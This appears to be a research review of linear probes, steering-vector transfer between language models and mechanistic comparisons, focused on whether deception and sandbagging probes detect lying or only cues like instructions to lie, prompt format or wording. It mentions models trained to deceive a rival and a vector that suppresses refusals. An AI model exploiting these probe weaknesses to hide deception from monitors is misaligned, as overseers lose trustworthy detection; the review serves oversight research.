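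Average results can also hide differences between individual features. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

#### Weak support for a universal feature space

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data represent different parts of one universal set of features, so an affine map can connect their representations. They fitted maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, mostly on text typical of pretraining data, and used them to transfer steering vectors. A vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests had about the same effect whether it came from that model or was mapped from the other. This is their clearest result, although each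 point on their curves averages only 15 responses.

Their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. In one test, they steered the 9B model with its own vector and with one carried from the 2B model, and the resulting preferences between pairs of answers were highly correlated across questions. But the 9B model prefers some answers even without steering, and those preferences affect both sets of scores. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation would be exactly 1. Correlating only the changes from the unsteered scores would avoid this problem.

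In another test, they took one sparse autoencoder for the 2B model and one for the 9B model, matched their features by index, and used a linear map to predict the 2B decoder vectors from the 9B ones. The prediction error had a Frobenius norm of about 114. Random matrices gave much larger errors, which they took as strong evidence of a linear relationship.

An error of 114 is about what two unrelated dictionaries would give. Each dictionary has 16,384 vectors, so if every vector has length one, as is usual, the total squared length is 16,384. The regression uses 3,584 predictors, which would remove about 3,584 from this total even if the dictionaries had nothing in common. The square root of the remaining 12,800 is 113. The random matrices probably gave larger errors because their rows were much longer. There is also no reason to expect a close match, since two separately trained autoencoders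 list their features in unrelated orders.

Their transfer method also departs from the steering rule by adding the map's constant f to each carried vector. The derivation above shows that this constant should cancel. Including it adds the same offset to every steering vector, whatever the vector's meaning. The effect is small only if f is short compared with the mapped vector.

### Transfer between families

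Transfer between families is a harder test because the models usually have different tokenizers and training data. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also transferred steering vectors between models, including across families. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, trained it on the same data that produced the steering vectors, and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps. Success with a nonlinear map is weaker evidence of shared linear directions, since such a map can rearrange activations in ways that no linear probe could capture.

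Probes may also transfer less well between small models than among the three that Sadeghi and Becker tested. In an informal experiment with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, a topic probe carried between two Llama models through a map fitted on 10,000 general texts reached 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of the target model's own probe. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71% for topic, 64% for toxicity and near chance for sentiment.

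The small Gemma and Qwen models may still represent the properties similarly despite these results. When the experimenter fitted the map on the topic dataset, accuracy fell to 50%, even though these texts should have been more relevant. That looks more like a poorly fitted map than a property missing from one of the models. The test also used only one pair of models from different families, so it can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of the choice of models, layers or fitting method.

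#### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that the directions that affect outputs in language models from different families agree approximately up to a rotation.

One method finds, for each word, the direction in a model's residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. It averages the model's Jacobian over many texts. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change at one layer changes the activation at the last layer. If J is this average and u is the word's output vector, the word's direction is Jᵀu.

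They computed these directions for 23 models from five families and compared the angles among 1,456 words, using a version of CKA corrected for chance similarity. For models from different families, mean CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 late in the network. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The output vectors alone gave 0.64, so a large part of the agreement reflects how the models arrange their vocabulary rather than what happens in earlier layers.

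They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions of 300 other words from one model to another. The carried directions had 92% of the steering effect of those carried by an unrestricted linear map. This suggests that the linear map is mostly a rotation, with little stretching. However, the 92% is relative to another fitted map, not to the target model's own directions. A linear map with thousands of weights per coordinate may also fit poorly with only 6,000 examples, which would make the rotation look better by comparison.

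If A's activations are related to B's by an invertible matrix, the word directions change by the probe rule, because each one measures how strongly an activation favours a word. Murphy and Brostow nevertheless use them for steering, which follows the other rule. The two rules agree if the map is a rotation, apart from overall scale, so the success of their method is some evidence that the map is close to a rotation.

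Rotations also worked between very different kinds of model. The vector from "dog" to "elephant" in a Llama model trained only on text, once rotated, changed how a vision-language model described a photo of a dog. Image classifiers trained without text also responded to rotated word vectors for objects that the researchers had left out of the fit. But these tests concern words and visible objects, and a property such as deception may not correspond to any single word.

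### From successful transfer to shared representation

A simple map that carries a probe or an activation between two models does not by itself show that they represent a property in the same way. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) criticizes this inference in model stitching. The problem is clearest when researchers fit the map using the labels of the task they then test.

Suppose an image classifier recognises ten kinds of animal, and another system assigns each kind a random code of 100 numbers. An affine map can stitch the two together just by sending each code to a typical activation for the matching animal in the classifier. The classifier's remaining layers would then name every animal correctly, although the codes contain nothing about shape, colour or texture. The stitched system works because both sides distinguish the same ten classes, even though they represent animals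 differently.

#### Fitting without labels

A map fitted on neutral text can't match classes in this way, because the fit uses no information about which texts are positive. Sadeghi and Becker, and Chen and colleagues, fitted their maps on neutral text. Oozeer and colleagues reportedly trained theirs on the same data that produced the steering vectors, which does not rule out this kind of matching.

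Even when the map is fitted without labels, a carried probe can score well on a property that B doesn't represent. Suppose A represents whether a statement is true, with s = 1 for true and s = −1 for false, while B represents only its topic t. In both the neutral texts and the test set, t equals 0.6s plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The best linear prediction of s from B's activation is then 0.6t, so a truthfulness probe carried from A to B becomes a topic probe. If the noise is normally distributed, this probe still separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.86.

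No linear probe on B can do better, so the carried probe retains 100% of the target's own performance even though B doesn't represent truth. On a test set where topic and truth are unrelated, the carried probe's AUROC would be 0.5. A high retention ratio is therefore convincing only if a probe can't score well on the test texts by using a correlated feature, such as topic, in place of truth.

#### Shuffled pairs

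A linear map can overfit just as a probe can. If it is fitted on fewer texts than the activations have coordinates, it can match almost any pairing of activations. Testing on new texts exposes much of this overfitting. Researchers can also refit the map after pairing each text's activation in model A with a different text's activation in model B. If a probe still transfers through the refitted map, its success doesn't depend on the two models responding similarly to the same text.

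Murphy and Brostow used a control of this kind, a rotation fitted on shuffled words. Sadeghi and Becker instead kept the normal map and shuffled the concept labels. They computed mean differences in the source model from the shuffled labels, mapped them to the target model, and measured their cosines with the target's real mean difference. The 95th percentile of these cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 across cases, so whether a cosine of 0.5 after mapping is impressive depends on the pair of models. Large values can arise by chance because even meaningless mean differences tend to lie along the few directions in which activations vary most.

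In 10 of the 12 cases, the real carried vector exceeded its threshold. The two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma did not.

#### Restricted maps

The strongest of these controls is to restrict the map to a rotation. A rotation preserves every dot product, so it can match two models' activations closely only if the texts' similarities to one another are already nearly the same in both models. Unlike an unrestricted linear map, it also can't amplify a weak signal for a property in one model to match a strong one in the other.

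Sadeghi and Becker fitted a rotation for each pair of models on the same neutral texts, dropping the extra dimensions when the models' widths differed. In 10 of the 12 cases, the rotation carried probes about as well as the full linear map, retaining 80 to 95% of above-chance AUROC. The two exceptions were again the sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which retained 57% and 76% with a rotation and 86% and 91% with the linear map. Differences in scale between directions are a likely reason.

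In these three models, much of the disagreement between probe directions for truthfulness and sentiment is a difference in coordinates. The rotations worked without labels and across model families, and they could do little to create a match that wasn't already there. The probes may still be tracking a substitute such as topic or wording, because models given the same texts may respond to it in similar ways.

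## What equal detection accuracy shows

Deception probes for several models can have the same AUROC because the deceptive test texts share a cue, such as an instruction to lie, that every model represents. In that case, equal accuracy doesn't show that the models represent deception in the same way, or even that they represent it at all.

### How a cue produces equal accuracy

Suppose a cue appears in a fraction p of the positive texts and a fraction q of the negative ones. A probe that detects only the cue ranks a positive text above a negative one when the cue is in the first and not the second. If both texts have the cue or neither does, the scores tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Therefore

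AUROC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2.

This formula does not depend on the model. If 95% of the lies and 5% of the honest replies contain the cue, the probe's AUROC is 0.95 in every model that represents the cue clearly.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. By the formula, only about 7% of the honest replies deny knowledge. Probes for two unrelated models could both score about 0.92 on such data by detecting "I do not know".

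A probe may also transfer successfully because both models represent the same cue. For example, a probe that detects an instruction to lie will still work in a second model that represents the instruction.

### Probes that detect the instruction to lie

Many deception datasets make the model lie by using a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to guide the model's behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to train probes on such data. Researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply after an honest prompt and after a dishonest one, then fit logistic regression to predict which prompt preceded the reply. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't use the truth of the statement. Each example is therefore labelled by its prompt, whether or not the model would have lied.

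Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculates how often the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree. Suppose a model lies at a rate d_h after the honest instruction and d_d after the deceptive one, and the two instructions are equally common. The labels then agree on a fraction

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of the examples. In Jayabahu's experiments, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the fraction was 1 and the data could not distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Llama-3.1-8B lied 12% of the time after the honest instruction and 69% after the deceptive one, which gives 0.785.

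As a control, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no answer, so none was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 on a random split of the data and 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials with reworded instructions.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found the same thing in Gemma 3 models. Between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive contained a correct answer, because the model had failed to lie when told to. A lie detector should give these examples low scores, but the probe's AUROC was almost the same for them as for actual lies (0.998 and 1.000 on the 27-billion-parameter model, 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4-billion-parameter model). Kumar thinks the probe is more likely to be detecting the prompt than an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out.

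Spontaneous lies, which the model was not instructed to tell, are much harder to detect than instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, but these figures pool both kinds of lies. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies on the 8B model and 2% on the 70B model. The paper notes that the missed lies are subtle, and in one case the false reply has nearly the same wording as the truthful one. The two high AUROCs therefore provide little evidence about whether the models represent spontaneous lies in similar ways.

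*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much such cues help probes detect sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The models differed as well as the text, so the missing cues may not explain the whole difference.

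### Words, formats and authors

Probes can also use cues in the wording of the texts. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious requests fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models when the researchers removed the most predictive words, which shows that the probes depended heavily on those words. But a probe with no useful cues would score about 0.5, so the remaining text probably contained cues that misled the probes.

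Format affects probes for evaluation awareness, the property with the least consistent accuracy across models. Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions, unlike most prompts from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses four sets of prompts and a series of rewrites to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The probes mostly detected the structured format of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

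When a dataset contains text from several models, a detector can also use signs of which model wrote each text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that use text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) rather than the activations of the model being monitored. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the comparison mixed texts from different models, but 2% when the honest and sandbagging texts came from the same model. They could also tell apart honest texts by different models, so they had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. An activation probe could learn the same shortcut if its positive and negative examples came from different models.

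### New datasets and new styles

A probe that relies on a cue usually fails on a dataset where the cue no longer correlates with the label. In an informal test of five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, an experimenter fitted logistic probes on each of three public deception datasets, which cover roleplay, insider trading and sandbagging. Each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out texts from the same dataset. The mean AUROC on the other two datasets was 0.468 over 30 tests.

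Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the replies, so none of the five models had lied. Their probes could only detect features of another model's text, which they did about equally well.

The failures were also similar across models. Probes trained on roleplay ranked the sandbagging replies backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The probes probably learned the same cue, which accompanies lies in the roleplay dataset but honest replies in the sandbagging dataset. If so, the models share a representation of something other than deception.

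Kumar found similar failures between three other datasets. Probes scored at least 0.982 on the dataset they were trained on but between 0.147 and 0.874 on the others, and refitting them at the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't help. Kumar therefore concludes that different kinds of deception occupy separate regions of a model's activation space, but different cues in the three datasets would produce the same failures.

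Kumar also tested the probes on replies in eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang and formal academic prose.

| Gemma 3 model | AUROC, ordinary text | Mean AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The four models look identical on ordinary text, but their probes respond very differently when the style changes. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes more of the stylistic cues the probes had learned.

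Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. Mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar attributes the recovery to the more varied training data, but the 27B model's probe had also moved from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without the extra styles already reached 0.921. Most of the 27B model's increase from 0.485 therefore came with the change of layer, and varied training added only 0.062. The recovery also doesn't show that the probe detects lying because, as Kumar acknowledges, it may have learned signs of the deceptive prompt that persist across styles.

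### Equal accuracy with opposite rankings

Two probes can be equally accurate on familiar texts and disagree almost completely on new ones, even in the same model. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the prompt contains a secret bit that the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe fitted there could be tracking either. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − a for the required answer.

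Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to play the game, using different wordings, and fitted one probe on ally trials with a reference wording and another on ally trials with a second wording. Both probes perfectly classified held-out ally trials that used the second wording. On the same rival trials, the first probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.986 and the second's was 0.080. A researcher who saw only the ally trials would have judged the probes equivalent.

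The second experiment used Gemma-2-9B models that Jayabahu had trained by reinforcement learning to play the game. The models deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. The bit was therefore still linearly readable, although the first result alone could suggest that the model had hidden it. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples. Because the prompt gives the bit explicitly, these probes may just be detecting a stored copy of it.

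The choice of layer also matters. At earlier layers, probes fitted only on ally trials also ranked the rival trials perfectly. Two researchers who chose different layers could therefore get probes that track different things, without being able to tell from the ally trials.

### Lies and honest replies with the same text

If a lie and an honest reply use the same words, a probe can't separate them by wording. Al Zami and colleagues selected every reply in the hazardous-question dataset that was exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They then compared several directions with 1,000 random ones.

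Each persona direction is the difference between a model's mean activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. In three of the four models, one such direction ranked lies across the whole benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on the identical replies, the three main persona directions scored within the range of random directions on Llama and Qwen, and only at the edge of that range on Gemma. On Mistral, one direction did clearly better than chance.

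Another direction, from Al Zami and colleagues, did better on this test. They inserted the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then took the mean difference between the two cases. This knowledge direction separated lies from identical honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The models therefore differ in a way that their similar results on ordinary deception data would not show. However, the test controls only the reply, so the questions could still contain cues.

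Researchers can also match the prompt across true and false answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. They therefore placed both answers to each question after the same character prompt, and many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

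They also built three test sets in which truth conflicts with a cue that a probe might rely on instead: how probable the text is, what the character believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. In the last set, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score the correct "(13)" higher than the wrong "[11]". Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three, but its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so its success on the last test is less surprising.

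### A deception probe across families and formats

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tests whether a deception probe transfers between model families when the way of eliciting lies also changes. The study compared honest answers and roleplayed lies about 24 simple facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. It used 48 neutral prompts as anchors, took activations at a relative depth of 0.65, and standardised the anchor coordinates within each model. Probes trained on one family and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.933 (range 0.87 to 0.98).

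Nyoma then added a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Mean AUROC was 0.873 when only the format changed and 0.821 when both the family and the format changed. Nyoma concludes that the signal is not an artefact of the template.

The new format rules out the exact wording of the roleplay prompt as the only cue. But in both formats the model lies because the prompt tells it to, so a detector of instructions to lie could also transfer.

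Prompt length is another possible cue, because the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched, then repeated the test across families. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held up, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

A probe that relied only on length would have fallen to an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the padded honest prompts scored higher than almost all the lies, so the filler must have affected the scores. Nyoma found that Phi-3's activations were unusually sensitive to the filler and considers this case unresolved. Transfer clearly holds after length matching in only one pair of families, and the length-matched results don't cover the change of format that gave 0.821. *Rift* is therefore good evidence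 that small models share a linear signal associated with being told to lie, but weaker evidence that they share a representation of deception.

### Models without a readable signal

Probes are also not always equally accurate across models. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) studied decision quality, a property that linear probes can read in some models but barely in others. The paper defines it narrowly, as how badly a model predicts a token compared with what its confidence would suggest. Carmichael measures how well a probe reads this property by the rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's loss on each token, after controlling for the model's highest output probability and the length of the activation vector. Carmichael treats correlations up to 0.15 as too weak to distinguish reliably from noise.

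The correlation was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B and 0.093 in Llama-3.1-8B, although those two have the same width and number of layers. The correlation did not exceed 0.12 at any layer of either Llama model, and a nonlinear probe on Llama 3.2 3B did little better.

The Pythia models allow a more controlled comparison because they share a training recipe. Three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer scored between 0.100 and 0.106, while six with other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the weak models, Pythia-1.4B, reached 0.314 early in training, then lost most of the signal even as its predictions improved. Carmichael attributes the difference to the architecture. No other Pythia model in the study has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count.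 Repeating the training from other random seeds would show whether the loss is a consistent effect of the configuration.

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation length removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average. Confidence is available in every model, so without these controls it can make probes look similarly successful even where the remaining signal differs. Probes for high-stakes conversations and truthful answers work about as well on Llama-3.1-8B as on other models, so its result here doesn't mean that it is hard to probe in general.

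### Checks that make equal accuracy informative

A text-only baseline shows how much accuracy is possible without activations, but only if it uses all the text the model was given. Kumar's word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, but it almost certainly wasn't given the system prompts, whose different wording would have revealed the labels. The probe's activations did depend on those prompts, so Kumar's result doesn't rule out that the probe relied on surface cues in them. If a baseline given all the text matches the probe, the probe may still detect something deeper, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

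Matched texts give stronger evidence because they remove the cue instead of estimating its effect. To test for deception, a researcher can put true and false answers after the same prompt, or compare identical replies that are lies in one context and honest in another. Where exact matching is impossible, a researcher can build test sets in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues also recommend comparing honest texts with other honest texts, since a deception detector that separates them is detecting something other than deception.

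Testing on held-out domains can reveal cues that the researcher hasn't thought of. The researcher should train a probe on each dataset in turn, test it on all the others, and keep its sign fixed, since choosing the sign afterwards requires labels from the new domain. Repeating this in every model also shows whether the probes fail in the same way. If they all reverse on the same dataset, as in the roleplay test, they probably share a cue.

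Agreement on individual texts shows whether equally accurate probes make the same distinctions. Two probes that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of texts, so only agreement above 82% suggests that they tend to misclassify the same texts. The correlation between their scores within each class is a finer measure. A cue that both probes rely on would raise both measures, so the comparison is most informative on matched texts from a domain that neither probe was trained on.

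## Evidence about mechanism

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not how the model computed that information or whether the model uses it. Two models could therefore classify texts alike, and even share probe directions once their activation spaces are aligned, while reaching the answer by different steps. Researchers study those steps by working out the full algorithm of very small networks and by changing the activations of larger models to see how the output responds.

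### The clock and the pizza

The most closely studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and argued that equally accurate networks can use different procedures, which they called the clock and the pizza.

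Both procedures start by placing each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. On a 12-hour clock (p = 12) with k = 1, w is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

The clock procedure adds the two angles. For example, 300 degrees plus 90 degrees is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer whatever the inputs.

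The pizza procedure instead averages the two points. For 10 and 3 the average is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15 degrees and only 0.26 from the centre. All pairs with the same sum have averages on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by doubling the angle. Here that gives 30 degrees, or 1 again. Doubling needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary neurons can compute absolute values easily. The score for answer c is

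|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3 but 0.97 for 7 and 6, although both pairs sum to 1. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so a single circle can't distinguish the two sums. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

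Networks using the clock and pizza procedures both give the right answer, but a linear probe for the sum would give different results on them partway through the computation. After the clock procedure adds the angles, a probe can read cos(w(a + b)) directly. After the pizza procedure averages the points, neither coordinate is correlated with cos(w(a + b)) over all pairs, so a linear probe cannot recover it until the network has doubled the angle.

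### How architecture changes the procedure

Zhong and colleagues used two main tests to tell the procedures apart. The first compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two input points. The two responses are the same in the pizza procedure, which uses only the average of the points, but the clock procedure multiplies the inputs, so the response to one depends on the other. The mean cosine between these responses, measured as gradients, was 0.99 in a transformer that gave equal attention to every token and 0.33 in a standard transformer.

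The second test checks whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b. It divides the typical spread of scores among pairs with the same difference by the spread over all pairs. A ratio near zero means the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza procedure. The ratio was 0.17 with equal attention and 0.85 with standard attention.

The researchers then varied the strength of attention continuously between these two designs. As attention got stronger, the learned procedure changed fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Design alone can therefore change how these tests classify a network, even when the training data are the same and accuracy is perfect.

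Most of the networks used neither of these two procedures. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left identifying these networks' procedures to later work.

### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

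The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be factored this way, so each frequency instead narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave one candidate.

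Few frequencies are needed. McCracken and colleagues model the score of each answer as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies, so the correct answer scores m. They prove that it beats every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus, called p above. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. For n = 5,900, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

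Their main evidence is that first-layer neurons in all the architectures they tested have nearly the same form. The input to each neuron is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are constants. Replacing the neurons with fitted curves of this kind usually preserved the network's accuracy, although later layers of transformers also needed terms in a + b.

This argument could hold even if Zhong and colleagues are right about the circuits. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a standard search algorithm, which stays the same whether a programmer implements it with a list or a queue. In an appendix, they relate the dispute to David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical form of that procedure. Two networks can match at one of these levels and differ at another.

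A follow-up by an overlapping team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The team downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published, took a group of neurons with the same frequency in each, and found the principal components of the neurons' inputs. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance in each network, and the points formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce.

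The shared disc is strong evidence that both networks average their inputs, but it doesn't by itself explain why their gradients were so different. A component with less than 1% of the variance can still affect the output, so it is less certain that the two circuits are the same than that they have a large part in common.

Another of their architectures shows that networks in the same class can differ in what a linear probe can read. This network concatenates the two input points instead of adding them, and its first layer keeps all four coordinates: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group it with the others because the disc is a linear projection of this four-dimensional shape. But a linear probe can read cos wa exactly from the four coordinates, whereas on the disc the best linear probe explains only half of the variance of cos wa.

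The choice of coordinates can also make a familiar procedure hard to recognise. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks used all frequencies rather than the small set typical of addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses a transformer in coordinates that suit multiplication. Every nonzero number modulo 7, for example, is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ modulo 7, their product is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying the numbers adds their exponents, so a network could multiply with the same kind of circle it would use to add.

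Mathematical results on simpler systems also depend on what counts as an implementation. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that systems with the same behaviour need not share even approximate internal structure, although the smallest linear systems with nearly the same behaviour do share approximate structure.

### Medical failure modes in Llama and Qwen

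Researchers can't yet write out a large language model's procedure for most tasks, so they compare models less directly. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, compared how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B represent three kinds of mistake on medical exam questions. Each model answered every question ten times. If at least six answers were correct, Liu labelled the long wrong ones as overthinking. Another language model sorted the other wrong answers into factual errors and faulty reasoning.

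Liu trained probes to identify the kind of mistake from the activation at the last token of each answer. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Liu also computed the mean difference between correct answers and each kind of mistake.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over three kinds of mistake | 51.5% | 46.9% |
| Mean cosine among the three directions | 0.820 | 0.339 |
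| Best layer for factual errors | 17 of 32 | 24 of 28 |
| Best layer for faulty reasoning | 15 of 32 | 9 of 28 |
| Best layer for overthinking | 17 of 32 | 5 of 28 |

Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change the angles between its directions, so a rotation can't explain the difference in cosines. The result is therefore more informative than a raw cosine between a Llama direction and a Qwen direction would be.

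It can come from a difference in scale, though. Suppose each of the three directions is the sum of a shared part, which separates correct answers from all mistakes, and a part specific to one kind of mistake. If the specific parts have equal length and are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, the cosine between two directions is

|s|² / (|s|² + |e|²),

where s is the shared part and e is a specific part. For Llama's 0.820, the specific part is 0.47 times as long as the shared part. For Qwen's 0.339, it is 1.40 times as long. Shrinking the shared part to a third of its length would turn Llama's cosines into Qwen's. Such a change removes no information, and every linear probe would still have an exact counterpart.

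The cosines depend about as much on the fitting method as on the model. In Llama, the cosines involving logistic probe weights were 0.23 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the mean differences, although both methods classified the mistakes about equally well. Llama's cosines also vary by layer, from low in early layers to above 0.9 in later ones.

Each model was also tested on its own answers, so the two models read different texts. Overthinking made up 31.0% of Llama's wrong answers and 15.8% of Qwen's. Factual errors are hard to separate from faulty reasoning. Cohen's kappa was 0.61 between two medical students and 0.30 for the language model's labels. Running both models on the same set of written answers would remove the difference in texts.

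Liu measured how much of each direction is specific to one kind of mistake. The models look more alike on overthinking, the category with the most reliable labels, where the value was 0.119 in Llama and 0.152 in Qwen. Most of the difference between the models comes from factual errors, where Qwen's value was 0.662. The study is good evidence that the two models arrange these directions differently, but weak evidence that they reason differently.

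Liu also tried to correct the mistakes by steering. None of 29 settings on Llama or nine on Qwen reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering did change 38 to 56% of Llama's answers in the conditions that Liu examined, and adding the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. A control in which Liu steered the model's refusals worked, so faulty code probably didn't cause the failure. Steering can fail in different models for different reasons, so its failure in both models isn't evidence that they share a mechanism.

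### Transformers and state-space models

Mechanisms seem most likely to differ between architectures that handle earlier text differently, as transformers and state-space models such as Mamba do.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compares these architectures on associative recall, a task in which a model reads a list of pairs, such as "cat 4, dog 7", and must then give 4 when "cat" appears again. Transformers and a model called Based solved the task completely, and Mamba and DeltaNet came close. Two other state-space models, H3 and Hyena, failed.

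Transformers commonly solve such tasks by induction. They first link each item to the one before it, then look for an earlier copy of the current item and return whatever followed it. The state-space models generally seemed to form the association only at the last position, in a single layer. On closer study, Mamba did use induction, but it made the link with short convolutions (small filters over neighbouring tokens) rather than with its state-space component.

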